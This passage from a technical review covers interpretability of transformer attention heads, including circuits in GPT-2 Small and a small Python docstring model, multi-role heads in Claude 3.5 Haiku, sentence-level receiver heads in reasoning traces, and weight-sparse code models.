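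But the numbers change abruptly between cases that look almost the same to a programmer. GPT-2 Small's circuit grows from one head position to 1,264, or nearly nine positions for each of the model's 144 heads, when the code needs a third parenthesis. The larger figures may be too high, because Rai and colleagues added heads in order of their individual effects, which doesn't always produce the smallest set. Even the smallest circuits are less compact than they look, because they include every feed-forward layer in full. Testing those layers too would have taken too much computation.

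It is also unclear whether the heads that matter most have readable maps. Wen and colleagues compare two earlier studies of language models whose results seem to conflict. In one, researchers disabled heads one at a time and found that the most important head in a layer usually had no readable pattern. In the other, they trained the model further to use fewer heads, and most of the remaining heads had a recognisable role, such as following syntax or attending to rare words. The results may differ because the remaining heads could adapt only in the second study. A few readable heads may be enough for the task once they have adapted, but the further training also changes them, so their maps may no longer describe the original model.

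## Heads with several jobs: from a Python docstring model to Claude 3.5 Haiku

The clearest account of how attention heads process Python comes from a small model with four attention layers and no feed-forward layers. In 2023, two researchers traced how it completes a function's documentation, and its attention maps made sense at almost every step. They also found that one head did two different things in the same prompt. Many parts of a model can contribute to one prediction, as with brackets, but a single head can also serve many predictions, so a map that is easy to read on one kind of text can be a poor guide to what the head does on another.

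### Completing a docstring

A docstring is a description written inside a Python function. One common style lists the arguments in order, each after the word `param`:

```
def resize(image, mode, width, height, scale, depth):
    """Change the size

    :param width: number of columns
    :param height: number of rows
    :param
```

The next word should be `scale`. On simple docstrings of this kind, the model was right about 75% of the time, even though the researchers used random words as names so that it couldn't rely on their meaning. They then added arguments that the docstring skips, like `image`, `mode` and `depth` here, so the model could no longer succeed by counting lines and had to identify which argument follows `height` in the definition. It was right in 56% of these harder cases, compared with 17% for guessing.

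To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output with the output it produced on a prompt where some of the names were changed. If the model then did worse, the head had carried something that depended on the changed names. The table shows the process from the first layer to the last. Head 1.4 is head 4 in layer 1, counting both from 0.

| Head | Current token | Attends to | Information it brings |
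|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | `height` in the docstring | the `param` before it | `param` came before |
| 1.4 | the comma after `height` in the definition | `height` | the name `height` |
| 1.4 | the last `param` | `height` in the docstring | the name `height` |
| 2.0 | `scale` in the definition | the comma before it | `height` came before |
| 3.0 and 3.6 | the last `param` | `scale` in the definition | the name `scale` |

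In the third row, head 1.4 works as an induction head. The current token is `param`, so the head attends to a token that followed an earlier `param`. The last position then holds the name `height`, and the position of `scale` soon holds the information that `height` came before it. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match the two positions and copy `scale`. The researchers were less sure of head 0.2, which they found with a quick separate test.

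The maps of these heads fit the account but would not have been enough to discover it. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to all the arguments in the definition and give the right one only about twice as much weight as the others. Head 2.0's map shows `scale` attending to a comma. The comma matters only because head 1.4 has already stored the name `height` there, which head 2.0's map doesn't show.

Head 0.4's map is even less informative. This head causes head 1.4 to attend more to the more recent of two earlier `param` lines, but its own attention is mostly on the marker at the start of the text, so a viewer could easily dismiss it as inactive. The further into the text a token is, the more tokens share head 0.4's attention and the less the marker gets, so the marker's share shows roughly how far along the token is. When the researchers swapped the two arguments' position information, head 1.4's pattern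 hardly changed. When they swapped head 0.4's attention at the two arguments, the pattern reversed.

As a final check, the researchers kept eight heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from altered prompts, and the model was right 42% of the time. Keeping three more heads raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model. Removing two particular heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so some heads were making it less accurate, as Rai and colleagues later found with parentheses.

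### The same head on other text

Head 1.4 attends to the previous token in the definition and acts as an induction head in the docstring. Which of the two it does depends partly on the current token. When the researchers placed `param` before and after three random words, the head attended from the second `param` to the first of the three words. With commas in place of `param`, it attended mostly to the comma itself and the tokens just before it. With most ordinary words, it attended only to the start marker.

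A follow-up study collected about 5 million rows of this head's attention maps from 5,000 samples of the web text and code in the model's training data. A row counted as explained if one simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of its pattern. The head most often attended to the previous few tokens. The next most common categories were inactivity and patterns that fitted none of the definitions. For two common tokens that start an indented line, about 87% of rows were unexplained. Many of these seemed to show a third job, in which the head attends from a new line to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

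The researchers then tested three jobs on short Python prompts. At a single token, they redirected all of the head's attention to the start marker and measured how often the model still predicted the right next token.

| Job of head 1.4 | Normal attention | Attention moved to the start marker |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to a deeper-indented line | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to the previous token | 100% | 80% |

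This is unusually direct evidence that the weights affected the answer, because the researchers changed nothing else in the head. Moving the attention at other tokens had little effect. But the prompts came from only three templates, so the table doesn't show how much each job matters in ordinary code. The researchers also made no real progress in explaining how a single head does all three jobs. They suspect that models learn to reuse heads because it saves parameters.

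### All 144 heads of GPT-2 Small

A head in a tiny model might have to do several jobs because the model has so few heads. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked at every head in GPT-2 Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's 12 attention layers, using the outputs of the layer's heads joined end to end. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a long list. In samples of 30 features per layer, the researchers could interpret about 80% on average.

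Each feature's direction then has 12 pieces, one for each head. The share of feature i that belongs to head k is the length of that piece divided by the total length of all the pieces:

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features with the largest shares for each head. They found that all ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

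That figure depends on what counts as a different job. Eight more heads had only one or two exceptions among their ten features. All ten features of one head in layer 5 tracked the topic of the text, but the head counted as having several jobs because some of the topics were unrelated. But ten features is a small sample, and a head whose ten strongest features agree may still have other jobs. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that heads with several jobs are the norm in this model.

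Kissane and colleagues checked one case without the autoencoder. Head 10.2 appeared both to copy digits from earlier in the text and to complete web addresses. They removed each head in layer 10 in turn, and removing 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks. *Copy Suppression* describes an exception, the neighbouring head 10.7, which has one main role across the whole training distribution. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. This account explains 76.9% of the head's effect.

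Heads that seem to do the same job can also differ. In GPT-2 Small, heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads. Suppose a file contains `x = 1` and `y = 2`, and a new line begins with `x =`. A head that matches only the current token, `=`, would attend to both `1` and `2`. A head that also matches the token before it would attend only to `1`. On random tokens, head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the expected token when only one token matched. Head 5.1 gave less than 0.3 when one token matched and more than 0.7 when at least two did. When Kissane and colleagues broke the longer matches in real text, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. If both heads attend to the same token on a given prompt, their maps don't show this difference.

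### One behaviour spread over two heads

A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with models that store more features than they have neurons.

Suppose a model is processing `return`, and two heads give these weights to earlier tokens:

| | Start marker | `total` | `limit` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
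| A minus B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A head can carry several kinds of information, adding one kind while subtracting another. Suppose head A adds the names of the variables it attends to and head B subtracts them. The two contributions from `limit` cancel, and the start marker adds almost nothing because its value vector is close to zero, so only the name `total` remains. Neither map shows this result, and both make `limit` seem important. The same heads could have two more behaviours, with head B alone carrying the type of `limit` and head A alone carrying the values of both variables.

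A head with several jobs doesn't have to be in superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron always adds the same vector, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers can distinguish them only by using other neurons. But a head can write its different results in different directions, so later layers can distinguish them without using other heads.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for superposition using a multitoken transcoder, a substitute for an attention layer that consists of many features instead of a few heads. For each feature, it detects information at one position, moves it to other positions and writes out a result. The pattern that moves the information is a weighted sum of the original heads' maps:

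$$P_f=\sum_h \ell_{f,h}A_h$$

A_h is the attention map of head h, and the head loading ℓ_{f,h} measures how much feature f uses that head. Loadings can be negative. In the example, the feature for the name `total` has a loading of 1 on head A and −1 on head B.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clean patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the first break in repetitive code, and a group of features with similar loadings performed induction in code. They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

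They say this makes them moderately more confident in attention superposition, and ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The result could also arise partly because two readable heads cover different cases of the same job, like GPT-2 Small's two induction heads. Limiting a feature to one of them would then also hurt. Luger and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the transcoders, wrote in 2026 that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. As an example, they would want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear across several heads together.

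*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces the attention layer with thousands of new heads, each of which is rarely active and writes in only one direction. The new heads include cleaner versions of familiar ones, such as induction heads. Researchers can also train a model from the start in a way that discourages superposition.

### Why a head attends where it does

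A transcoder takes the original heads' attention as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to `total` and not to another variable. For this, Kamath and colleagues developed query-key attribution, the method they used to explain the "Aunt Sally" completion. They first rewrite the vectors at the two positions as sums of features. An attention score multiplies the two vectors together, so it also splits into a sum over pairs of features:

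$$\text{score}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\left(u_i^{T}W_{QK}\,u_j\right)+\text{other terms}$$

Here a_i is the strength of feature i at the attending token, b_j is the strength of feature j at the token it attends to, and u_i and u_j are the features' directions. W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and the expression in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The other terms cover constants and whatever the features don't capture. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion and separates the expression in brackets, which depends only on the model's parameters, from the strengths, which change with the text.

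Kamath and colleagues also need to choose which heads to explain. For every link between two features, they calculate how much each head contributed, then examine the heads with the largest contributions.

In one of their cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. The answer depended on attention from the colour word to "banana" in two sets of heads. In the first set, which they call concordance heads, yellow and banana features together raise the attention score, while red and banana features lower it. In the second set, discordance heads, these effects are reversed. Attention in the concordance heads leads towards "Yes", and attention in the discordance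 heads leads towards "No".

An attention map averaged over the two sets of heads could look the same for both questions, with the colour word attending to "banana" each time. Separate maps would show that different heads were active, but not what made them active.

Kamath and colleagues tested this account on the yellow version of the prompt. They weakened a yellow feature and added a red one, only in the input these heads use to form their queries. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads seem to check simple sums. When the model judges whether 18 + 5 = 23, concordance heads attend from "23" to "5". If the question has 6 instead of 5, discordance heads attend to the "6".

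This is good evidence about these prompts because the researchers changed the specific features they believed were responsible. It is unclear how far the evidence extends. The researchers don't know what range of properties the heads can check, and they warn that a head's label describes only its role on the prompt under study.

Besides lacking an automatic way to account for competing tokens, the method leaves part of each vector unexplained, which can keep researchers from tracing a computation further back. In a multiple-choice question, the method showed that a "correct answer" feature attracted attention to the right option, but unexplained terms hid much of how the model had computed that feature. Many current models also include position in the attention calculation in a way that the vectors alone don't show, so the basic formula needs to be extended. The analysis of the induction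 case left position out, although a model presumably needs it when the text mentions several aunts.

### HeadVis: chosen prompts and ordinary text

To see what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what those passages have in common. Luger and colleagues' tool, HeadVis, does something similar for attention heads, which they say are harder to display for three reasons. A neuron has one number per token, while a head has a weight for every pair of tokens. A head also combines two processes, one that determines where it attends and one that determines what information it carries. Each process can use many dimensions, whereas a neuron's output has only one.

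HeadVis shows several views of an attention head, including where it attends most strongly across a large collection of texts, the feature pairs behind any chosen attention weight, and plots of its queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that a head's behaviour on broad text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

One early-layer head was already known to help the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broad text, it also connected the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The three jobs formed separate clusters in the plots. From the features, the head seemed to link the parts of any year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

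Earlier work had found that a head in the middle of the network selected the answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It was also active in dialogues and when the model labelled the sentiment of a text. In each case, it seemed to find whatever the model was about to mention and copy it. Luger and colleagues think this head, by contrast, probably has one general job, although different features are involved each time. They say they can't yet describe the job precisely enough to test it.

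So a narrow set of prompts can hide a head's other jobs, or make a general job look like a specialized one. Carefully chosen prompts can also make a head look more consistent than it is. The head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" tends to link a place to something that doesn't belong with it. In 98% of 185 test sentences that each listed five cities and a country, the head attended most from the country to the one foreign city. But in ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this pattern, and some weren't about places at all.

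HeadVis also found induction heads that match something other than identical tokens. When one of them processed "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", because the features matched on the sound at the end of a line. Others matched a word with its translation or its opposite. The early induction heads often copied literally, while the later ones generally matched more loosely. If code models have similar heads, a high attention weight between two differently named variables could come from induction based on their shared role in the program, but the attention map alone wouldn't show that role.

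### Other ways to take attention scores apart

Lee and colleagues start from a property that the researcher chooses, such as a word's category. They compare queries with keys that share the property and keys that don't, while keeping everything else the same. The difference shows which directions in the queries and keys respond to the property. They first tried this on a single artificial head, where they knew the right answer. Swapping the relevant parts of two keys moved all the attention from one token to the other. But when the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head squeezed them together and the method miscounted them. The method also found directions for word categories in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Because a person has to choose the property, the method can't find one that nobody has thought of.

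Franco and colleagues instead trace a head's attention back to contributions from earlier parts of the model. Their method improves on the one in Franco and Crovella's *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025). For sentences like the one about Ann and Bob, the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B shrank from 688 components to 87, which is still many to examine for one name. A language model could describe 63% of the contributions in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the much larger Gemma. The test was fairly lenient, because a description only had to fit the strongest examples significantly better than random ones. More encouragingly, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that attention in the Pythia heads it studied generally became easier to split into a few parts as training went on.

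In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the features of GPT-2 Small's heads into explicit rules. Under one rule, a feature becomes active when "then" follows an earlier "If". About 100 such rules describe most features well, although the fit is worse in later layers. More than a quarter of the features also had rules in which the head attends to a token and the information it carries from that token makes the feature less active. A heatmap therefore doesn't show whether a bright cell marks evidence for or against the output.

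### Little of this involved code

Only the two studies of the four-layer model tested heads on code. Jermyn and colleagues noticed features that respond to code, but they didn't test those features on a programming task. The cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku involve names, bananas, multiple-choice questions, years and places. The studies of GPT-2 Small and the tests by Lee, Franco and their colleagues on larger models also used ordinary language or artificial data.

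Heads in large code models plausibly have several jobs too, since heads in both the four-layer model and Haiku do. If so, the CodeLlama head that reliably selects the number of closing parentheses may do much more than that, especially since Rai and colleagues found it with a very narrow set of prompts. HeadVis could help researchers check, because Luger and colleagues have released its interface and put the heads of one small open model, Gemma 3 1B, online. The released version doesn't accept custom text, so anyone who wants to compare a head's behaviour on chosen Python functions would have to add that feature.

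## Attention between the sentences of a written reasoning trace

Tools such as HeadVis trace a single weight in an attention map to the features behind it. Researchers can also average attention over whole sentences of the long reasoning trace that many models now write before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* and compared the result with two measures that don't rely on reading maps. Their paper is probably the best recent case that attention identifies what an output depended on. However, the three measures agree only weakly, and most of the evidence comes from math problems.

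### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues mainly studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 48 layers of 40 attention heads each. They picked ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved in 25–75% of attempts, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

At that length, each head has about 9 million weights. For every pair of sentences, the researchers averaged the weights from the later sentence's tokens to the earlier sentence's tokens. This leaves about 10,000 cells per head, each the average of about 850 weights.

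They then calculated how much attention each sentence received, on average, from sentences at least four places further on. Most heads spread this attention fairly evenly, but some concentrated it on a few sentences. Kurtosis measures this concentration:

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here xᵢ is the attention that sentence i receives, x̄ is the mean over the n sentences and σ is the standard deviation. The kurtosis is 8.1 if nine sentences receive 0.001 each and a tenth receives 0.011, but only 1 if five receive 0.001 each and five receive 0.003 each. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads, and for most purposes they used the top 16.

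Heads that scored high on half of the problems also tended to score high on the other half (a correlation of 0.67), so being a receiver head is a fairly stable property. Receiver heads also tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But randomly chosen heads already had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this similarity isn't specific to receiver heads.

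GPT-4o had labelled each sentence by its function. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that make a plan, express doubt ("Wait…") or check earlier work, and least to calculations, the most common kind of sentence. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model, showed the same pattern. The Qwen reasoning model gave the most-attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention as its base model did on the same traces, but the Llama models showed no such difference.

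Kurtosis doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, so a head that puts 99% of its attention on a sink in the prompt can still count as a receiver head because of how it distributes the remaining 1%.

To test whether receiver heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues removed them and compared the drop in accuracy with that from removing other heads in the same layers. With no heads removed, the model solved 64% of the 32 test problems. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference. With 256 removed, accuracy was 49% for receiver heads and 53% for the others, and with 512 removed it was 28% and 37%. The last difference was statistically significant, but 512 is over a quarter of the model's heads, so the result is weak evidence about the 16 heads whose maps supplied the main results.

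### Changing a sentence, or blocking attention to it

In one trace, the model works out how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the right answer, 19.

To measure how much such a sentence matters, Bogdan and colleagues cut the trace just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They did the same from just after the sentence and compared the final answers. Often the model simply wrote the same sentence again in other words, so they kept only the continuations that began with a sufficiently different one:

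$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

S is the original sentence, T is its replacement, and A and A′ are the final answers with and without S. The KL divergence is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution. It would be 0.83 if 80% of the runs with S and 20% of the runs without S gave the right answer, and all the other runs gave the same wrong answer.

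Sentence 13 had the highest importance in its trace. Across all the traces, planning and doubt again ranked above calculation. Self-checking sentences had fairly low importance, even though receiver heads attend to them strongly. The ranking also depends on the test. When the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer, calculations changed the answer most. That test misses the importance of sentence 13, because a plan doesn't help until the model has carried it out.

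In the second check, they blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the predicted probabilities for each later token changed. In the example, blocking the sentence that casts doubt on the 20-bit answer strongly affected the later sentence about a conflicting result of 19. This check intervenes directly on attention, but it acts on all 1,920 heads together, so it can't show that any particular head's map was right. The model was also never trained on text with an unreadable sentence, so some of the effect may be a reaction to the blocking itself.

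### How closely the three measures agree

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocking | 0.19 | 0.10–0.28 |
| Blocking and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12–0.27 |

The first two rows compare one score per sentence, and the third compares scores for pairs of sentences. The correlation in the third row rises to 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart.

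Receiver-head attention and resampling agree consistently but weakly. They correlated positively in 18 of the 20 traces, but with a correlation of 0.22, receiver-head attention would put about 57 of 100 random pairs of sentences in the same order as resampling does, compared with 50 by chance. Bogdan and colleagues reasonably point out that resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that blocking leaves out, so even perfect measures wouldn't agree completely. They recommend receiver-head scores mainly because the scores take little compute.

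Some of the agreement may come from a sentence's position. A later sentence competes with more preceding text for attention, but it is also closer to the sentences that attend to it, and these effects may not cancel. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this and report no sign that it invalidates their results, but their only correction was to ignore nearby sentences. They also varied the number of receiver heads, using 16 to compare sentence types, 32 for the example above and 64 for the correlation with resampling.

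In slides for *Thought Branches*, a follow-up paper, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) state that the methods converge on the same sentences, which fits the worked example better than it fits the correlations. They also describe a case without any anchor. They took a trace the model had written for a prompt containing a hint about the answer, and moved longer and longer parts of it to a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer gradually more often, with no single sentence at which it switched. A map that picks out a few bright columns would be poorly suited to showing influence spread across so many sentences.

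A five-day student project on legal reasoning, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, also found influential sentences, but they mostly stated recalled facts rather than plans. Attention was again only weakly correlated with causal importance, so that result may generalise better than the finding about which kinds of sentences matter.

### Rewarding the tokens that attract attention

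In the usual training of reasoning models, software checks the final answer, and every token in the response then gets the same credit or blame. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) used attention to decide which tokens should get more credit or blame. (This is a different Li from the one who compared models with programmers' gaze.)

They first calculated how far back each head looks on average:

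$$d=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,(t-s)$$

One study averaged the attention maps of the roughly 30% of heads that attend over the shortest distances within the response to get a local map, and did the same for the heads with the longest distances to get a global map. A planning token is one at which the local map suddenly reaches further back, typically at the start of a phrase. An anchor token is one that receives a lot of attention in the global map from tokens 10 to 100 places later. In 53% of cases, a peak in this later attention came with or just after a peak in how far back the local map reaches, compared with 37% by chance.

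The formula counts attention to sinks like any other attention. At position 500, a head that gives 0.9 to the first token and 0.1 to the previous one has an average distance of about 449. A head that always attends to a definition 200 tokens back has a distance of 200, so the first head, which is inactive, counts as more global. Averaging the group may therefore mix heads that retrieve earlier steps with many that do very little.

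To test the anchors, Li and colleagues replaced single tokens in 70 mathematics problems and let the model continue. Replacing an anchor produced a continuation with less word overlap with the original (0.53) than replacing a low-scoring token did (0.63). In some examples, the model switched to another strategy. But lower overlap doesn't always mean different reasoning. If "cost" becomes "price", every later mention may change while the argument stays the same.

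In training, they multiplied the credit or blame for selected tokens by 1.5. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column combines planning and anchor tokens. "Uncertain" tokens are those where the model's prediction was spread over many options.

| | Equal credit | Random tokens | Uncertain tokens | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | 52.6 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 63.1 |
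| Questions from mixed subjects | 48.0 | 47.8 | 48.0 | 50.1 |
| Mathematics, 4B model | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| Mathematics, 4B model, longer responses | 44.8 | 44.7 | 44.5 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics, 8B model | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |

Li and colleagues ran good controls. Extra weight on random tokens hardly helped in mathematics, and extra weight on every token raised the 8B model's accuracy only to 39.8. When they instead gave the extra weight to the 40% of tokens with the lowest attention scores, the model's accuracy fell to 32.5. The attention scores evidently contain information useful for training.

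The training gain supports selecting these tokens, but it doesn't show that they are plans and anchors. The scores might mainly separate content words from filler. Later text refers back to quantities and definitions more than to "the" or "of", and extra credit for filler probably doesn't help training, whatever role the other tokens play. A control that gave extra credit to content words chosen without using attention would help separate these explanations.

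Li and colleagues are inconsistent about causation. They write that their anchor score reflects something that "causally governs" the model's planning, but later deny that attention maps are "complete causal decompositions of reasoning". The later statement fits their evidence better. Papers also use the word "anchor" differently. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) uses "anchor head" to mean a head in which a token attends almost entirely to itself.

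### What averaging gains and loses

A map with 144 rows is small enough to read, and a sentence is often a better unit than a token. Information from different tokens mixes in the later layers, so attention to a full stop may draw on the whole sentence. In a sentence map, that attention counts toward the whole sentence.

But the average doesn't show how the attention was distributed. Suppose a later sentence has six tokens and an earlier one has seven, which gives 42 weights. If one token attends to a crucial number with weight 0.84 and the other 41 weights are zero, the cell is 0.02, the same as if all 42 weights were 0.02.

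This average can also favour short sentences. If every later token gives 0.6 of its attention to a single word in an earlier sentence, the cell is 0.15 when that sentence has four tokens and 0.025 when it has 24. LineVul added up the scores in each line, which favoured long lines. Calculations often take many tokens because they contain many digits and symbols, while "Let me check that" takes few. Sentence length could therefore explain part of the preference for planning and doubt over calculation, a possibility that Bogdan and colleagues don't discuss.

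Averaging over heads loses even more, because it hides which head made a link, and neither kind of average shows what the head carried. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) uses a finer test on a model with 32 heads that writes out a trace while counting characters in a long text. Silencing one head, only at the trace characters that follow a separator, reduced the share of fully correct traces from 87% to 39%, while the format stayed valid. The paper calls the head "successor-like" because of where it attends, and states that the name doesn't assume a particular function.

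### The text has a structure of its own

Any coherent explanation refers back to its own earlier steps. In the binary example, the model writes that it had earlier thought the answer was 20 bits. A reader can see the link to the earlier sentence without an attention map, and a model needs to attend to that sentence just to produce the reference. Attention between the two sentences shows how the model wrote consistent text, but it doesn't show that the comparison determined the answer.

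As in the Tower of Hanoi example, a model asked what a short Python loop prints might simply recognise the program, then write ten sentences that trace the loop. Each sentence would attend to the one before it, and the attention map would look like that of a careful calculation. The models tested in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) depended much more on whether the prompt contained the final answer than on the reasoning in it, and they could write coherent reasoning when they already had the answer. The paper suggests that written reasoning may often be a rationalisation, though it tested mainly one set of text problems in an artificial setting.

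Resampling deals with part of this problem. If the model gives the same answer whatever it writes after some point, the later sentences aren't needed for that answer, and Bogdan and colleagues left them out. But a sentence can be important without accurately describing the computation, because the vectors at its position can hold more than its words express.

None of these results comes from writing or debugging code. Two smaller follow-ups on receiver heads, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads* and *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models*, also used mathematics. Resampling should transfer to code fairly easily, because a test suite can check each of the 100 resulting programs. Sentence maps would need more adaptation, since a trace about code often contains drafts of the program. A line such as `else:` is not a meaningful sentence by itself, and it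 is unclear whether to average its attention alone or with that of the block it introduces.

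## A weight-sparse Python model whose circuits can be read

Averaging attention over sentences makes a map smaller without simplifying the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI simplified the model itself. They trained models on Python code with so few connections that a person can trace some computations down to single parameters. ("Weight" in the title means a learned parameter, not an attention weight.) For three small tasks, we can compare the attention maps with a mechanism that is largely known. In one of these tasks, the essential attention head has a completely flat map.

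### Training with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every parameter is non-zero, so each neuron reads from every entry of the residual stream. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest parameters in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about 1 parameter in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also set about three quarters of the values computed inside each layer to zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, so this training discourages superposition.

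Most of the models had 8 layers and could read 256 tokens. They were trained on code written by OpenAI's language models, and over a quarter of it was deliberately simple and repetitive. The heads were unusually small, with 16 entries per query or key compared with 64 in CodeBERT. Gao and colleagues had the impression that small heads were more likely to perform a single function.

They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is one neuron, one entry of a query, key or value, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data, which is called mean ablation. They searched automatically for the smallest set of active nodes that kept the task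 loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The resulting circuits had, on average, about one sixteenth as many edges (non-zero parameters between nodes) as circuits in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged performance on the task, so those nodes are necessary for it.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues also worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose three that looked simple, so the circuits for the other 17 tasks may well be harder to explain.

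### Closing a string

After `print("hello`, the model should continue with `")`, and after `print('hello` with `')`. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in three steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron becomes active at either kind of opening quote. A second neuron is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening quote.
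3. The head's output raises the score of `")` if it is positive and of `')` if it is negative.

Suppose the opening quote gets a weight of 0.9, and the second neuron's value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one. The head's output is then 0.9 or −0.9, but the attention map is the same in both cases. The map shows which token the answer depends on, but not whether that token is a double or single quote, because the value carries that information.

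Gao and colleagues tested whether the query could be treated as constant. Fixing it across all the training text raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for removing the head's output, so the simplification is good but not exact. The two neurons and the head's entries have 41 edges in total, most of which lie outside this circuit.

### Counting brackets with a flat map

In the second task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. It first marks opening brackets in the residual stream. A head in layer 2 has queries close to zero and nearly constant keys, so softmax gives every token about the same weight. The head's value is high at opening brackets, so its output is roughly the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens.

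A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query. It also has a learned sink that doesn't belong to any token. When the average is low, the sink takes almost all the attention weight. When it is high, the weight moves to the tokens and the head raises the score of `]]`.

Some made-up numbers show how this works. Let m be the average from the first head. Suppose the second head's score is 200m, the sink's score is 7.5, and only one token competes with the sink. The weight on that token is:

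$$w=\frac{e^{200m}}{e^{200m}+e^{7.5}}$$

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average m | Weight w | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.08 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | 0.92 | `]]` |
| Nested list with a longer inner list | 2 | 80 | 0.025 | 0.08 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 42 | 0.048 | 0.88 | `]]`, wrong |

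The two errors in the table follow from the averaging. Each bracket contributes less to the average in a longer list, and a stray bracket in a comment counts like any other. Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the model. The error on long lists also occurred in the full model, before any pruning, and closely followed the size of the averaged value.

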